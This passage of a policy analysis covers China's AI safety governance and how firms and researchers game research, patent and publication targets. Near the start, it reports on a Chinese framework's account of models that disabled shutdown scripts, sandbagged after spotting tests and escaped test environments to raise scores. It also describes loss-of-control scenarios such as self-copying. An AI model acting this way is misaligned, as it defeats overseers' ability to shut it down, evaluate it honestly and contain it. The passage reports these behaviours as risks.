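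Each version of the framework has treated loss of control more concretely. In 2024 the drafters wrote that they could not rule out a future AI that acquired outside resources, copied itself, became self-aware and competed with humans for control. A year later they added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). They also made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. Version 2.0 also introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious. The level depends on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

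TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) also describes behavior that developers and testers had already reported. A box covers models that disabled a shutdown script so they could keep working and models that deliberately performed worse after recognizing a test. Some models broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. The preface warns that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and that its speed and direction could exceed what people can foresee and control. An appendix covers risk management for agents.

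These risks worry many AI safety researchers abroad, and they go well beyond the deepfakes and privacy breaches in the five-year plan. Yet TC260 also calls promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority". Its list of safety risks includes export controls by unnamed countries, which could cut China off from chips and software. It criticizes closed models because outsiders can't easily audit their safeguards, and open models because users can remove the safeguards. The criticism of open models is more awkward for China, whose developers have promoted open-weight models.

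Not everyone in the Chinese system considers loss of control urgent. Some months before version 3.0 appeared, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that people could lose control of general AI. It ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority because it thought loss of control was unlikely in the near term, according to AI Safety in China.

### Laws and standards in late 2026

China still had no general AI law in late 2026. Lawmakers had considered one in earlier legislative plans but have since focused on adding AI provisions to existing laws, according to the legal guide Chambers. For example, the revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has a clause that commits the state to supporting AI and attending to its risks, but the clause places no new binding duties on developers, as AI Safety in China pointed out.

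A broader AI law remains possible. The justice minister promised in March 2026 to speed up research and legislation on AI, and in August Sun Xiaobo, a senior diplomat, told a United Nations meeting that work on broader legislation was accelerating. Three groups of legal scholars have proposed comprehensive laws. The third, at Nanjing University, wants a short "basic law" that would leave the specifics to later regulations, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Some scholars have also raised extreme risks in their proposals. The legislature promised only to strengthen "legislative research", in almost the same words as the year before, although this time it gave AI a separate sentence.

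For now, government agencies write most of the specific rules. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* lists 2026 measures on agents, AI companions, deepfakes and the labelling of AI-generated content, and reports that the authorities have shifted their attention from writing rules to active supervision. The guidelines on agents, which the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies issued in May, come closest to addressing frontier safety. The agencies tell developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior, and they identify "operational loss of control" as a security risk. They also want users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

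Courts may give developers another reason to be careful. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains a Supreme People's Court opinion under which a provider of generative AI software is liable for harm only if it was at fault. According to the official commentary, the developer and provider of a more autonomous system owe a greater duty of care, relative to users. The standard is stricter for robots. Such liability makes safety more valuable to developers even without a government target, at least where victims can trace the harm to its source. It gives developers much less reason to address a model that deceives its testers but hasn't yet hurt anybody.

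Standards bodies are working on the technical details. In September 2025, months before the new five-year plan, TC260 released a document laying the groundwork for emergency response to AI incidents. The country's main AI standards body has since set up a working group on AI safety, AI Safety in China reported. A major standard-setting body's 90-page report on agents identifies 11 threats and proposes eight new standards. The fifteenth plan's safety language therefore largely endorses work already under way.

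### When regulation tightens

Political priorities can shift within a single planning period. In the cycle that Singer and Sheehan describe, Beijing tightens control over AI when growth and Chinese technology look strong and loosens it when both look weak. They divide the years since 2017 into four phases:

| Phase | Economy | China's view of its own AI | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Steady growth of about 6.5% a year | Still catching up | Minimal |
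| 2020 to late 2022 | Rebound to 8.4% growth in 2021 | Largely caught up, ahead in facial recognition | Crackdown on technology companies; rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | 3.1% growth in 2022; youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Behind, after the release of ChatGPT | Softer rules on generative AI; delay to a general AI law |
| From early 2025 | Weak | Strong again, after DeepSeek's R1 model | Unsettled |

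The third phase has the clearest example. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration published a draft rule that would have required developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all training data and outputs, which no developer could do. Scholars organized meetings and published objections, while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final version in July was much milder, and the NDRC had become its second signatory. One legal scholar expressed the prevailing view in the title of an analysis, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

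The evidence covers only four phases in one country, and the first fits the theory imperfectly. Growth was healthy then, but regulation was loose, apparently because China saw itself as behind. That suggests confidence in Chinese technology matters more than growth. If so, DeepSeek's success should have led to tighter rules, and to some extent it has. China began requiring labels on AI-generated content in September 2025 and issued rules on AI agents and companions in 2026, although regulators softened the companion rules overall before finalizing them.

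The phases also fit China's control over information better than its concern about frontier risks. During the loose third phase, senior Chinese academics began to warn about loss of human control, and China took part in the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. The Party leadership called for an AI safety supervision system in July 2024, and TC260 published the first framework two months later. Beijing's interest in loss of control may therefore not necessarily fall when a slump leads it to relax content rules, or rise during a crackdown.

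### Diffusion or general AI

The fifteenth plan also calls for "exploring pathways" toward general AI. According to AI Safety in China, it is the first major national policy document to use the term since a brief mention at a Politburo session in 2023. Analysts disagree about whether Beijing is pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI) or mainly wants diffusion, the spread of existing AI through the economy. A government racing for AGI would have more reason to tolerate the risk of losing control of AI than one that wants dependable tools for factories and hospitals.

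Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, argues that the Party wants both AI diffusion and frontier research, and expects each to help the other. Diffusion brings growth and political legitimacy, while frontier research gives China technology that foreigners can't withhold. He notes that the 2017 plan included general AI models and theory among its research topics. In 2020 the Beijing city government and the science ministry backed a new institute to build agents with core human cognitive abilities. In 2023 the city adopted measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI", and the national plan later used nearly the same wording.

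Part of the dispute is about translation. The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean AGI or general-purpose AI, and some of Johnson's examples fit the second meaning at least as well. At a meeting in June 2025, the industry ministry contrasted "general" large models with models for particular industries. Inner Mongolia held a "general AI" competition focused on applications. Johnson also concludes that the AI+ initiative made "applied AGI" a national benchmark, but the benchmark measures the use of agents and devices, which existing models can power.

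AI Safety in China reads the fifteenth plan as a move toward practical use, since the previous plan treated AI mainly as a frontier research field. It regards the phrase "exploring pathways" to AGI as deliberately cautious and implying no near-term timeline. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also argued in 2025 that AGI was not a national target. On balance, the texts support this view of the central government's priorities, because diffusion has percentage targets and dates, while AGI has a few institutes, some local programs and that phrase. Superiors can also grade a mayor much more easily on the adoption of AI agents than on progress toward AGI. Companies may be more ambitious than the state. Alibaba's chief executive, for example, has called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal.

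Diffusion isn't necessarily the safe option, however. The AI+ initiative promotes the rapid adoption of agents, and version 3.0 of TC260's framework lists losing control of agents as one of the main risks. The initiative sets a percentage target and a deadline for adoption, but compliance with the framework is voluntary.

### Wording and enforcement

Counting safety passages can exaggerate how much has changed. Xi's remarks, the AI+ initiative and the fifteenth plan all mention monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but Chinese officials routinely repeat a leader's phrases, so the three texts are better evidence of one decision by the leadership than of three separate commitments. Counting can also miss safety work, because a laboratory may do work that no plan mentions.

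Officials have also promised more than they have done. The Party called for an AI safety supervision system in 2024, but Singer and Sheehan found that months then passed without clear signs of a government-connected AI safety institution. Even binding rules can be too vague to enforce, as with the 2022 requirement that recommendation algorithms "actively transmit positive energy".

Officials also acknowledge gaps in testing. Three days after the release of version 3.0, 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on China National Radio's website, quoted Wang Zhiwei of the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology center. He said that China urgently needed routine professional testing to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safety guardrails.

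## Statistical studies of research and patent targets

When the Chinese government tied a large tax cut to research spending, companies did more research, but they also reported ordinary costs as research. When it tied the same tax cut to patents, companies acquired more patents, and average patent quality fell. Economists measured both responses using tax and patent records, mostly from 2005 to 2012. They did not study safety, so their results apply to AI safety only by analogy.

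### A tax cut with a threshold

The tax cut is part of a program called InnoCom, which certifies companies as high-tech enterprises and taxes their profits at 15 percent. The ordinary rate for Chinese-owned companies was 33 percent until 2008, when it fell to 25 percent. In 2015 InnoCom had a budget of about 100 billion yuan, more than China's 15 other innovation programs combined, according to *Mild Government Failure* (Wei, 2023).

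Before 2008, a company had to spend at least 5 percent of its sales on research to qualify. A reform that year changed the minimum to 6 percent for companies with sales below 50 million yuan, 4 percent for those with sales of 50 to 200 million, and 3 percent for those with higher sales. Applicants also needed enough graduates and high-tech products, and had to pass a special audit.

In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) used the tax returns of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. They found clear bunching, an unusual number of reported values just on the rewarded side of a threshold. In 2011, small companies bunched only at 6 percent, medium-sized ones only at 4 percent and large ones only at 3 percent. That pattern is hard to explain without the tax cut. The behavior of large foreign-owned companies also points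 to the tax cut. They did not bunch before 2008, when they had their own low tax rates, but they bunched at 3 percent once the reform abolished those rates.

Chen and colleagues then estimated what companies would have reported without the program by fitting a smooth curve to the companies too far from the threshold to respond. In 2011, reported research in the affected range was 25 percent above that curve for large companies, 17 percent for medium-sized ones and 10 percent for small ones. About half of the large companies that might have moved up to the threshold stayed below it, probably because they couldn't meet the other requirements or found certification too expensive.

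### One company's choice

A hypothetical company has sales of 300 million yuan and a taxable profit of 24 million. It spends 6 million, or 2 percent of sales, on research, but must report 9 million to get the lower tax rate. The table shows its options in millions of yuan, ignoring other tax breaks, the cost of certification and any later return on the research.

| Choice | Reported research | Real research | Profit before tax | Tax rate | Profit after tax |
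|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 6.0 | 6.0 | 24.0 | 25% | 18.00 |
| Stop just short of the threshold | 8.9 | 8.9 | 21.1 | 25% | 15.83 |
| Reach it with real research | 9.0 | 9.0 | 21.0 | 15% | 17.85 |
| Do some research, relabel some costs | 9.0 | 6.8 | 23.2 | 15% | 19.72 |
| Relabel costs only | 9.0 | 6.0 | 24.0 | 15% | 20.40 |

Stopping 100,000 yuan short of the threshold costs the company about 2 million yuan, because reaching it lowers the rate on the company's whole profit. An honest company that does the extra research ends up 150,000 yuan worse off than if it had changed nothing, so it will do the research only if it expects to earn at least that much from the results later.

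Relabelling, which means reporting existing spending as research without doing anything new, is most profitable if nobody notices. However, Chen and colleagues estimate that its cost, including the risk of punishment, rises steeply as a company relabels a larger share, which makes a mixture of real research and relabelling attractive.

### Separating research from relabelled costs

Chinese accounting rules count research as an administrative expense, along with managers' salaries, business travel and office equipment. A company can therefore relabel a salary as research without forging an invoice. Inventing a purchase is riskier because the tax authority keeps records of transactions between companies. If companies were relabelling expenses, their non-research administrative expenses should drop suddenly at the threshold.

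Chen and colleagues found such a drop for all three sizes of company. For large companies, the drop was 0.8 percent of sales, about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify. They found no drop when they checked each group at the thresholds for the other sizes, and no sign that companies had misstated their sales.

The drop doesn't directly measure the relabelled share, because companies that choose to qualify differ from those that don't. The study therefore uses a model in which each company decides how much to invest and how much to relabel, adjusted until the simulated companies resembled the real large ones. In the model, relabelling accounts for an average of 24.2 percent of reported research spending, ranging from about 4 percent at the tenth percentile of companies to 42 percent at the ninetieth. Only companies that move up to the threshold have a reason to relabel,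 so the estimate applies to them and not to all Chinese research spending.

The other 76 percent was real research, although the companies would have done much of it anyway. The median company that responded to the tax cut increased its real research by 16 percent. The research also seems to have been useful, since doubling it raised productivity by an estimated 9 percent, within the range economists have found elsewhere.

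Some of the apparent relabelling may have been honest, because a possible tax cut gives companies a reason to look for research costs they had recorded as general expenses. When Chen and colleagues assumed that a quarter of the drop was genuine, most of their estimates barely changed.

### Six patents

The 2008 reform also linked the tax cut to patents. Officials scored each applicant out of 100, and a company needed 70 points to pass. Up to 30 points depended on patents and other intellectual property. A company could earn the top grade with one invention patent or six lesser items, such as design patents or software copyrights, and the rules let it buy them.

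Wei, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied about 90,000 owners of patents and software copyrights in one large city from 2005 to 2012 in *Losses from Trade*. In 2008, but not in 2007, companies competing for a tax cut clustered at exactly six items. Officials' scores for these companies rose with the number of patents up to six and then leveled off. The scores had no detectable relationship with how often later patents cited a company's patents, or with whether the company paid to renew them. Officials couldn't have known either outcome at the time, but the results suggest that they also couldn't judge patent quality.

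Before 2008, owners renewed about 80 percent of the patents they had developed themselves three years after the grant. For later patents, the rate was about ten percentage points lower, and citations declined too. The closest measure of commercial use is sales per worker in the following year. An extra patent was followed by a 4.1 percent rise in this measure before 2008 and a 0.9 percent fall afterwards, although a stricter comparison of each company with itself still found a small gain in the later period.

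The global financial crisis also began in 2008 and may have reduced patent quality everywhere. Wei and colleagues therefore compared companies that already had six items with companies that still needed more. Renewal rates fell by a further 3 to 4.5 percentage points among the second group, as one would expect if they were acquiring patents mainly for the tax cut. Some bought patents from companies that were not eligible for the tax cut, and agents advertised that they could find patents for applicants.

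Wei used a model of the city's economy to estimate the return on the program, and then changed the rules to see what would happen:

| Version of the program | Return on the tax cut |
|---|---|
| As designed | −19.7% |
| Officials recognize quality and reward only good patents | 7.8% |
| Companies cannot trade patents | −10.1% |
| As designed, but some companies also fake eligibility | −26.1% |
| Some companies fake eligibility, but bought patents don't count | −7% |

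The 19.7 percent loss depends almost entirely on Wei's assumption that it costs society 120 yuan to provide 100 yuan of subsidy. In the model, each 100 yuan of tax cuts makes companies about 100 yuan better off, so the useful research and the waste roughly cancel out. The earlier draft put the loss at 59 percent of the subsidy, which is another reason to treat the exact figure with caution. The gap between the first two rows is more informative, because it suggests that officials who could judge quality would have achieved much more with the same money.

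Chen and colleagues are more favorable to InnoCom. They estimate that the program raises overall welfare by 0.27 percent if companies learn as much from one another's research as studies elsewhere suggest. But their model doesn't include the incentive to collect low-quality patents.

### Local targets and patent subsidies

InnoCom was only one reason to file patents. *Haste Makes Waste*, a paper on subsidies that reward the number of patents, reports that central and local governments have set numerical patent targets since the mid-2000s, often in five-year plans, and paid large subsidies to meet them. Applications for invention patents grew from slightly over 10,000 in 1990 to about 1.5 million in 2020. According to slides for the paper, the main result of its growth model is that the subsidies reduce annual productivity growth by 0.19 percentage points and welfare by 3.31 percent, chiefly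 because of their effect on quality.

Earlier evidence is more encouraging. Lin, Wu and Wu (2021), in *Could government lead the way*, compared provinces from 1995 to 2010 and found that patent subsidies raised both the number of patents and several measures of their quality. The subsidies' explanatory power declined over time, possibly because early subsidies helped inventors protect existing inventions, while later ones encouraged people to produce patents for the money. Most of the study period was also before the 2008 reform.

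In January 2021 the national patent office told local governments to stop subsidizing patent applications by the end of June and to phase out payments for granted patents by 2025. Lin and colleagues and Wei and colleagues used data that end years earlier, so their studies can't show whether patent quality recovered. The order left InnoCom's tax rate in place. Guan, a legal scholar, describes a Chinese system that still links patents to subsidies, government procurement, tax benefits and regulatory advantages.

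The most recent evidence on AI comes from *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026), which estimates what patents are worth to listed companies from movements in their share prices. Chinese AI patents were worth more than other Chinese patents in every AI subfield, but less on average than American ones. Investors evidently think they have some value. But a patent that helps a company win a tax cut is worth something to shareholders even if the invention is useless, and the method leaves out unlisted developers such as DeepSeek.

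### Companies that only claimed to do research

Much of the research that Chinese manufacturers reported was probably real, although some companies may have reported research without doing any. König, Song and colleagues (2020) followed 123,368 Chinese manufacturers from 2007 to 2012 in *From Imitation to Innovation*, a working paper that the journal Econometrica published in 2022. About 15 percent reported research spending in 2007. Their productivity grew about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than that of similar companies that reported none, and they obtained nearly all the patents.

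König and colleagues then tried a version of their growth model in which some companies could collect research subsidies without doing research. It fitted best when about 10 percent of all manufacturers could do this. Their summary in *Innovation versus imitation* (König, Song and colleagues, 2022) calls this share "moderate", but only 15 percent of manufacturers reported any research, so it implies that about two-thirds of those reporting research were faking it. A version with no fakers fits the data about as well, so the true share could be anywhere from negligible to very large.

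Even the high estimate is compatible with the 24.2 percent found by Chen and colleagues, because they measured the share of spending, not the share of companies. In König's model, most of the fakers are unproductive companies, which would add little to total spending if they are also small.

The model also covers the misallocation of research money. Easier credit and other favors can lead large but unproductive companies to invest in research while more productive ones do not. König and colleagues estimate that halving the variation in such advantages and handicaps would raise long-run productivity growth from 3.6 to 4.7 percent a year. They also estimate that attempts to innovate succeeded about 5 percent of the time in mainland China and 9 percent in Taiwan, where the data cover 1999 to 2004. In the version of the model that includes fakers, genuine Chinese research is about as productive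 as Taiwan's.

### Gaming elsewhere

Companies in other countries can also relabel other spending as research. Economists were writing about relabelling under research tax credits by 1984, and Chen and colleagues note that it still worries governments in rich countries.

They also simulated replacing InnoCom with a credit like the American one, which they simplified to 20 percent of research spending above a base amount. Without relabelling, the credit would be a much cheaper way to increase research. If companies relabelled 24 percent of what they reported, as they did under InnoCom, the credit would be more expensive. The two would cost the same if companies relabelled about 14 percent.

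Any company that does research can claim a research tax credit, so auditors have to check many companies. Under China's InnoCom program, they can concentrate on a smaller group of applicants. The program's threshold makes gaming easy to see in the data, but it may produce less gaming than a smoother incentive would.

Many governments reward patents too. Since 2000, more than 50 countries have introduced a "patent box", a lower tax rate on income from patents. Companies can exploit it by attributing more profit to a patent than it earned. In a sample of 15 countries that Wei and colleagues cite, ten treated patents that companies bought the same as those they developed themselves. None of these studies used a single method to compare the amount of gaming across countries, so they provide no evidence that Chinese companies game research incentives more than others do.

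### If the target were safety

If Beijing offered a similar tax cut to AI developers that spent 3 percent of their sales on *anquan* (safety or security), a developer could count staff who already filter political content, protect personal data or defend its servers. Relabelling might be even easier than under InnoCom, because much of this work does qualify as *anquan*. InnoCom's record suggests that some companies would also do new safety work. But the split between relabelled and new work would depend on the size of the reward, the strictness of the audits and the definition of safety, so there is no reason to expect the 24 percent figure to apply.

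Rewarding the number of safety tests or papers would recreate the problem of the six patents. Officials who couldn't recognize a good patent would probably find it even harder to judge whether a test can catch a model that deceives its testers. A company eventually shows whether it values a patent by renewing it or letting it lapse, but a poor safety test may look adequate for years if nothing goes wrong.

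Researchers could look for gaming of a safety target in the same way, by checking whether test scores cluster just above a pass mark or whether spending in a neighboring category suddenly drops. These checks need data on many companies or models. The thousands of model filings might be enough, but there are too few frontier developers for a pattern among them to mean much.

The patent and tax studies support one prediction of the crowding-out account, that a numerical safety target would raise scores more than it would improve safety. They provide much weaker evidence for its central claim, that rewards for growth and capability reduce safety work. None of these economists checked whether companies cut product testing or accident prevention to pay for extra research, as they might under the multitask model. To test this for AI, researchers would need to compare safety staff and testing budgets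 at developers that face a capability target with those at similar developers that don't.

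## Publication targets and research misconduct

For decades, Chinese universities promoted and paid researchers largely according to how many papers they published and in which journals. Henry's *The Past and Present of Research Integrity in China* reports that Chinese researchers wrote 3.5 percent of the world's scientific studies in 1999 and 18 percent in 2015. The rewards helped create a market for paper mills, businesses that write and sell fake papers. Journals now retract Chinese papers several times as often as papers from the rest of the world. Since 2018 the government has told universities to rely less on paper counts, but there is little evidence that fraud has fallen.

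### How papers came to be worth money

In the 1980s Chinese institutions began judging researchers by how many papers they had in Web of Science, an international index of journals. They wanted to make Chinese research more visible abroad, and counting papers also spared administrators from judging the work itself. *Publish or impoverish* (Quan, Chen and Shu, 2017) describes scholars who needed indexed papers for promotion and universities that needed them for rankings and funding applications. In about 1990 the physics department at Nanjing University also began paying cash rewards for these papers, starting at $25 each. The university went on to publish more indexed papers than any other in China for seven years in a row, and other universities copied its policies.

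Government programs gave universities more to gain or lose. In 1995 the central government began giving extra money to selected elite universities, and an elite university's budget grew to about 12 times that of an ordinary one. *Invisible conflicts*, a study of young medical academics, reports that the current program, Double First-Class, has spent about 167 billion yuan since 2016 and included 147 universities by 2022.

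Quan and colleagues collected 168 cash-reward policies from 100 universities, issued between 1999 and 2016. The reward for a single paper ranged from $30 to $165,000. Ninety-nine policies set the amount by the journal's rank in its field, while only 15 took account of the paper's citation count. The average reward for a paper in *Nature* or *Science* rose from about $26,000 in 2008 to almost $44,000 in 2016, roughly five times a professor's average annual salary.

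The less prestigious universities paid the most, despite having the smallest budgets. These were the average rewards in 2016:

| University | *Nature* or *Science* | *PLOS One*, a large general journal | *LIBRI*, a minor library journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top tier (39 universities) | $38,846 | $401 | $216 |
| Second tier (73) | $53,823 | $783 | $434 |
| All others (1,124) | $63,187 | $1,661 | $642 |

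Under 118 of the 168 policies, only the first author could receive the reward. A colleague who spent a month checking the data would have earned nothing for that work, which is an example of the multitask problem.

Researchers could also earn large rewards without cheating. A professor at Heilongjiang University published 279 papers in one journal, *Acta Crystallographica Section E*, and collected more than half of the reward money his university paid out between 2004 and 2009. He kept finding new crystal structures and sending them to the journal because that paid better than a long project. *Misconduct discovered in Chinese research papers* (Physics Today, 2010) reports that in late 2009 the same journal's editors retracted 70 structures that they said researchers at Jinggangshan University had fabricated.

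Quan and colleagues relied mostly on policies they could find online, and they covered only the natural sciences, engineering and medicine. They didn't test whether universities that paid more published more or had more fraud. Their study is good evidence that the incentive was large, but establishing the incentive's effects requires other evidence.

### What researchers say about the pressure

In 2024, the journal *Research Ethics* published Xinqu Zhang and Peng Wang's interviews about research misconduct in China, the best known on the subject. Zhang and Wang spoke to 30 academics and five students at three elite universities, according to Enago's *Researchers from Elite Institutions in China Admit Committing Research Misconduct*. The interviewees admitted to falsifying data, plagiarizing, using students' work without crediting them and bribing journal editors, and said they had feared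 for their jobs.

Pressure to publish reportedly passed down the hierarchy much as growth targets pass down through local government. The Double First-Class program called on universities to climb the global rankings by publishing more in international journals, and universities passed the demand on to their departments. Semafor's *Chinese scientists admit to faking research over institutional pressure* (2024) reports that one faculty head told academics who missed their publication targets to "leave as soon as possible". A professor at Hangzhou Dianzi University told The Economist that many people who run universities come from government and know how to meet targets, but not how to help science flourish.

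Other Chinese scientists objected that the study was too negative and the sample too small. Thirty-five interviews can show how the pressure works but not how common misconduct is. People who admit to cheating also have a reason to blame their bosses. All three universities were under heavy pressure to publish, so the study doesn't compare their researchers with any who weren't.

Still, other research points the same way. Sun, Zhang and Jin (2025), in *Data Ethics Misconduct among Researchers*, used 25 interviews to trace how people come to mishandle data. *Enhancing Academic Integrity*, based on interviews and policy documents, also names institutional pressure as a cause. *China’s science, technology, engineering, and mathematics (STEM) research environment* reports a larger survey, in which 466 researchers answered a question about the system's problems. They most often named short-term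 thinking and the wish for instant success, and most often suggested less government intervention as a remedy. Some said they had to reshape their research to fit official priorities to get funding.

### Retractions per paper

Retractions provide firmer numbers, although they depend on someone noticing a problem and the publisher acting on it. Many come in batches. In 2017 the publisher Springer retracted 107 papers by Chinese authors from the cancer journal *Tumor Biology* because of faked peer reviews. In 2023 the publisher Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 articles with a Chinese co-author, according to Chemistry World.

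China's share of the world's retractions varies with the counting method. *The Universal Law of Academic Capital* (2026) quotes testimony to the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that put it at about 42 percent of retraction notices. Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian research magazine, cited a *Nature* analysis that put it at six in ten for 2014 to 2024. China also publishes a great many papers, so its retraction rate is more informative than its share. In the *Nature* analysis, journals had retracted 0.3 percent of China's papers from that period, three times the global average.

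China may not have the highest retraction rate. An earlier *Nature* analysis, which left out conference papers and countries that publish few papers, found 30.6 retractions per 10,000 papers for Saudi Arabia and 23.5 for China. Including conference papers from IEEE, the engineering society, raised China's rate to at least 30.

The most detailed recent comparison comes from Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, who examined 46,087 retractions since 1997. Authors with Chinese affiliations appear on 16.5 percent of the ten publishers' papers and 64.8 percent of their retractions. His figures imply the following approximate rates:

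| Publisher | Retractions per 10,000 papers with a Chinese affiliation | Retractions per 10,000 other papers |
|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | 8 | 3 |
| Wiley | 22 | 4 |
| Springer Nature | 27 | 6 |
| ACM (computing) | 33 | 0.2 |
| IEEE (engineering and computing) | 63 | 2 |
| Hindawi | 980 | 60 |
| All ten | 42 | 5 |

Across the ten publishers, papers with a Chinese affiliation were retracted about nine times as often as others. The gap appears at all ten and is too large for one publisher's policy to explain. It ranges from a little over twofold at Elsevier to about thirtyfold at IEEE and well over a hundredfold at ACM, so no single number describes the reliability of Chinese research. The nine publishers other than ACM were those with the most retractions, which probably pushes the overall rates up.

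A publisher's retraction rate also depends on how hard it looks for bad papers and how readily it retracts them, so a low rate doesn't necessarily mean there was little misconduct. Hindawi retracted nearly a tenth of its Chinese papers after Wiley bought it and investigated. ACM, by contrast, describes its threshold for retraction as "extremely high", and nearly all its retractions came from two conference proceedings in 2021.

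The three most-retracted researchers in the data, with 129, 112 and 98 retractions, are a German and two Japanese. Nearly nine in ten authors appear in only one retraction, which fits a market with many occasional customers better than a few serial frauds. Ivan Oransky, co-founder of the database Retraction Watch, told Sami in *Behind China’s retractions, a paper-mill economy built on incentives* that the paper-mill trade is "literally organized crime" and attributed the demand to careers that depend on publications and citations.

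Researchers in other countries also respond to targets. Semafor cites a 2023 paper on Britain, where the government funds universities based partly on their research performance. Papers published just before the assessment deadlines appeared in lesser journals and received fewer citations.

### Who catches the cheats

Embarrassed by the Hindawi retractions, the Chinese government ordered its first nationwide audit. *Universities look for misconduct in retracted papers* (Liang, 2024) reports that around the start of 2024, the education ministry told universities to look for misconduct behind retracted papers. Universities had to declare all their retractions since January 2021. By the time of the audit, journals had issued more than 17,000 retraction notices for papers with Chinese co-authors, according to *China conducts first nationwide review of retractions and research misconduct* (UKSG,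 2024). The authorities also set up a misconduct database, which they consult when awarding grants and prizes.

An audit like this depends on universities reporting on themselves, and they have reasons not to, much like an official deciding whether to report an accident. *A study on the content of integrity policies and research integrity management*, a review of Chinese universities' rules, found none that required staff to report misconduct or punished them for failing to do so.

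In 2026 a science blogger known as "Classmate Geng", who had dropped out of a doctorate, publicly accused five biomedical scholars at leading universities of fraud. Chen Zhiwen (2026), in *为什么全是生化医学？为什么是耿同学？*, argued that plenty of insiders could have spotted the problems but, unlike Geng, had grants, promotions and old teachers to think about. Huang Futao (2026), who studies higher education at Hiroshima University, asked in *为什么发现学术造假的，总是来自体制外？* why a blogger with public databases and image-matching software had spotted the problems before university committees, funding agencies and journals did. He pointed to the close ties between academic and administrative power in Chinese universities. Several of the accused held senior posts, so investigating them meant investigating the universities' own management.

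Consequences followed quickly once the accusations were public. Four prominent scientists had lost their posts by June, according to CNN Indonesia's *Empat Ilmuwan Top China Dicopot karena Manipulasi Data Riset* (2026). In July, journals retracted papers by the former life-sciences deans of Tongji and Nankai universities, according to Caixin's *《自然》回应“耿同学”打假 两篇论文撤稿一篇论文更正* (2026). In August, the National Natural Science Foundation announced 31 misconduct cases, including four that Geng had exposed. It canceled the grants involved and recovered the money, according to Caixin's *“耿同学”打假的四起学术不端案，被撤销项目追回资金* (2026).

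The health ministry has been publishing batches of paper-mill cases, mostly involving hospital doctors. 新华网's *第五批涉“论文工厂”学术造假行为调查处理结果公布* (2026) covers the fifth batch, which includes doctors who bought data or paid for ghostwriting. Several lost access to public research money for ten years and had to return bonuses. 科学网's *严重学术造假！国家卫健委通报一批调查处理结果* (2026), published in November, covers the 12 cases in the sixth batch. One doctor received a five-year funding ban for buying data for a paper that was never published.

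Chen thinks these penalties are far smaller than the gains from cheating, since offenders seldom lose their jobs. Tongji dismissed one author and demoted another, a harsher response than usual.

The science ministry's new rules also threaten penalties for institutions that hide misconduct. In Times Higher Education's *Crackdown on Chinese research misconduct ‘not a game changer’* (2026), Alicia Hennig of the Institute for Security and Development Policy in Sweden doubted that the rules would change much. Universities don't want to damage their reputations by punishing their own researchers, and the government may not want to damage its universities either. She may be right, though concealment has probably become riskier now that outsiders can check published images themselves.

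### Whether the reforms worked

Punishing misconduct does not remove the rewards for publishing, which the government has also tried to change. In 2018 it began a campaign against judging researchers only by their papers, titles, degrees and awards. In 2020 it threatened to suspend universities' access to national project funds if they kept judging researchers this way, according to Dudley in *Brave Enough to Tolerate Failure*. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* notes that the government also banned cash rewards for publications that year.

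A trial scheme announced in 2020 gave extra weight to work with strong academic impact and even more to work that served economic development or national security. Officials also asked universities to give researchers more freedom and to be "brave enough to tolerate failure". That advice is sensible for basic research, but it is hard to follow under project contracts in which reviewers check results against preset indicators.

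A deeper difficulty with the reforms is that somebody has to decide which work has impact, and that leaves more room for favoritism than counting papers did. In 2022 the education ministry was still promising to crack down on publications that depended on personal loyalties, according to China Policy's *quest for research integrity*. In September 2026, eight years into the campaign, the science ministry said that 123 universities and institutes were testing new ways to evaluate researchers, according to 每经网's *科技部：牵头开展学术不端撤稿论文专项整治工作* (2026).

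Some of the change began before Beijing ordered it. Zhejiang University paid $525 for a paper in a minor library journal in 2002 and nothing by 2010, while its reward for a paper in *Nature* or *Science* rose from $6,000 to $45,000 by 2015. This probably discouraged trivial papers, but it also made fabricating a breakthrough much more lucrative.

Misconduct continued after 2020. Several of the papers in the health ministry's latest batches were published in 2021, and the retracted papers by the two former deans dated from 2024 and 2025. In a survey published in 2024, 53.7 percent of trainee doctors at 17 hospitals in southwest China admitted to at least one form of misconduct. In the survey that Physics Today reported in 2010, about a third of more than 6,000 scientists at six top institutions did so. The two groups are too different to conclude from these figures that misconduct became more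 common, and neither survey can show how much misconduct there would have been without the reforms.

Retraction counts don't settle the question either. The median delay before retraction is 480 days at Hindawi and more than four years at PLoS, so many recent retractions concern papers from before the ban. Nobody seems to have measured the reforms' effects as carefully as economists measured those of the InnoCom tax cut. A good study might compare universities that were early to stop paying for papers with similar ones that stopped later. The reforms haven't eliminated the problem, and it isn't yet clear whether they have reduced it.

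### Counting AI safety papers

People often count China's AI safety papers to judge how seriously it takes the subject. Outright fraud is probably not the main problem with these counts. At IEEE's retraction rate for Chinese papers, the highest in the table apart from Hindawi's, only about six papers in every thousand would be retracted. Even if ten times as many were fake, 94 percent of the papers would be genuine.

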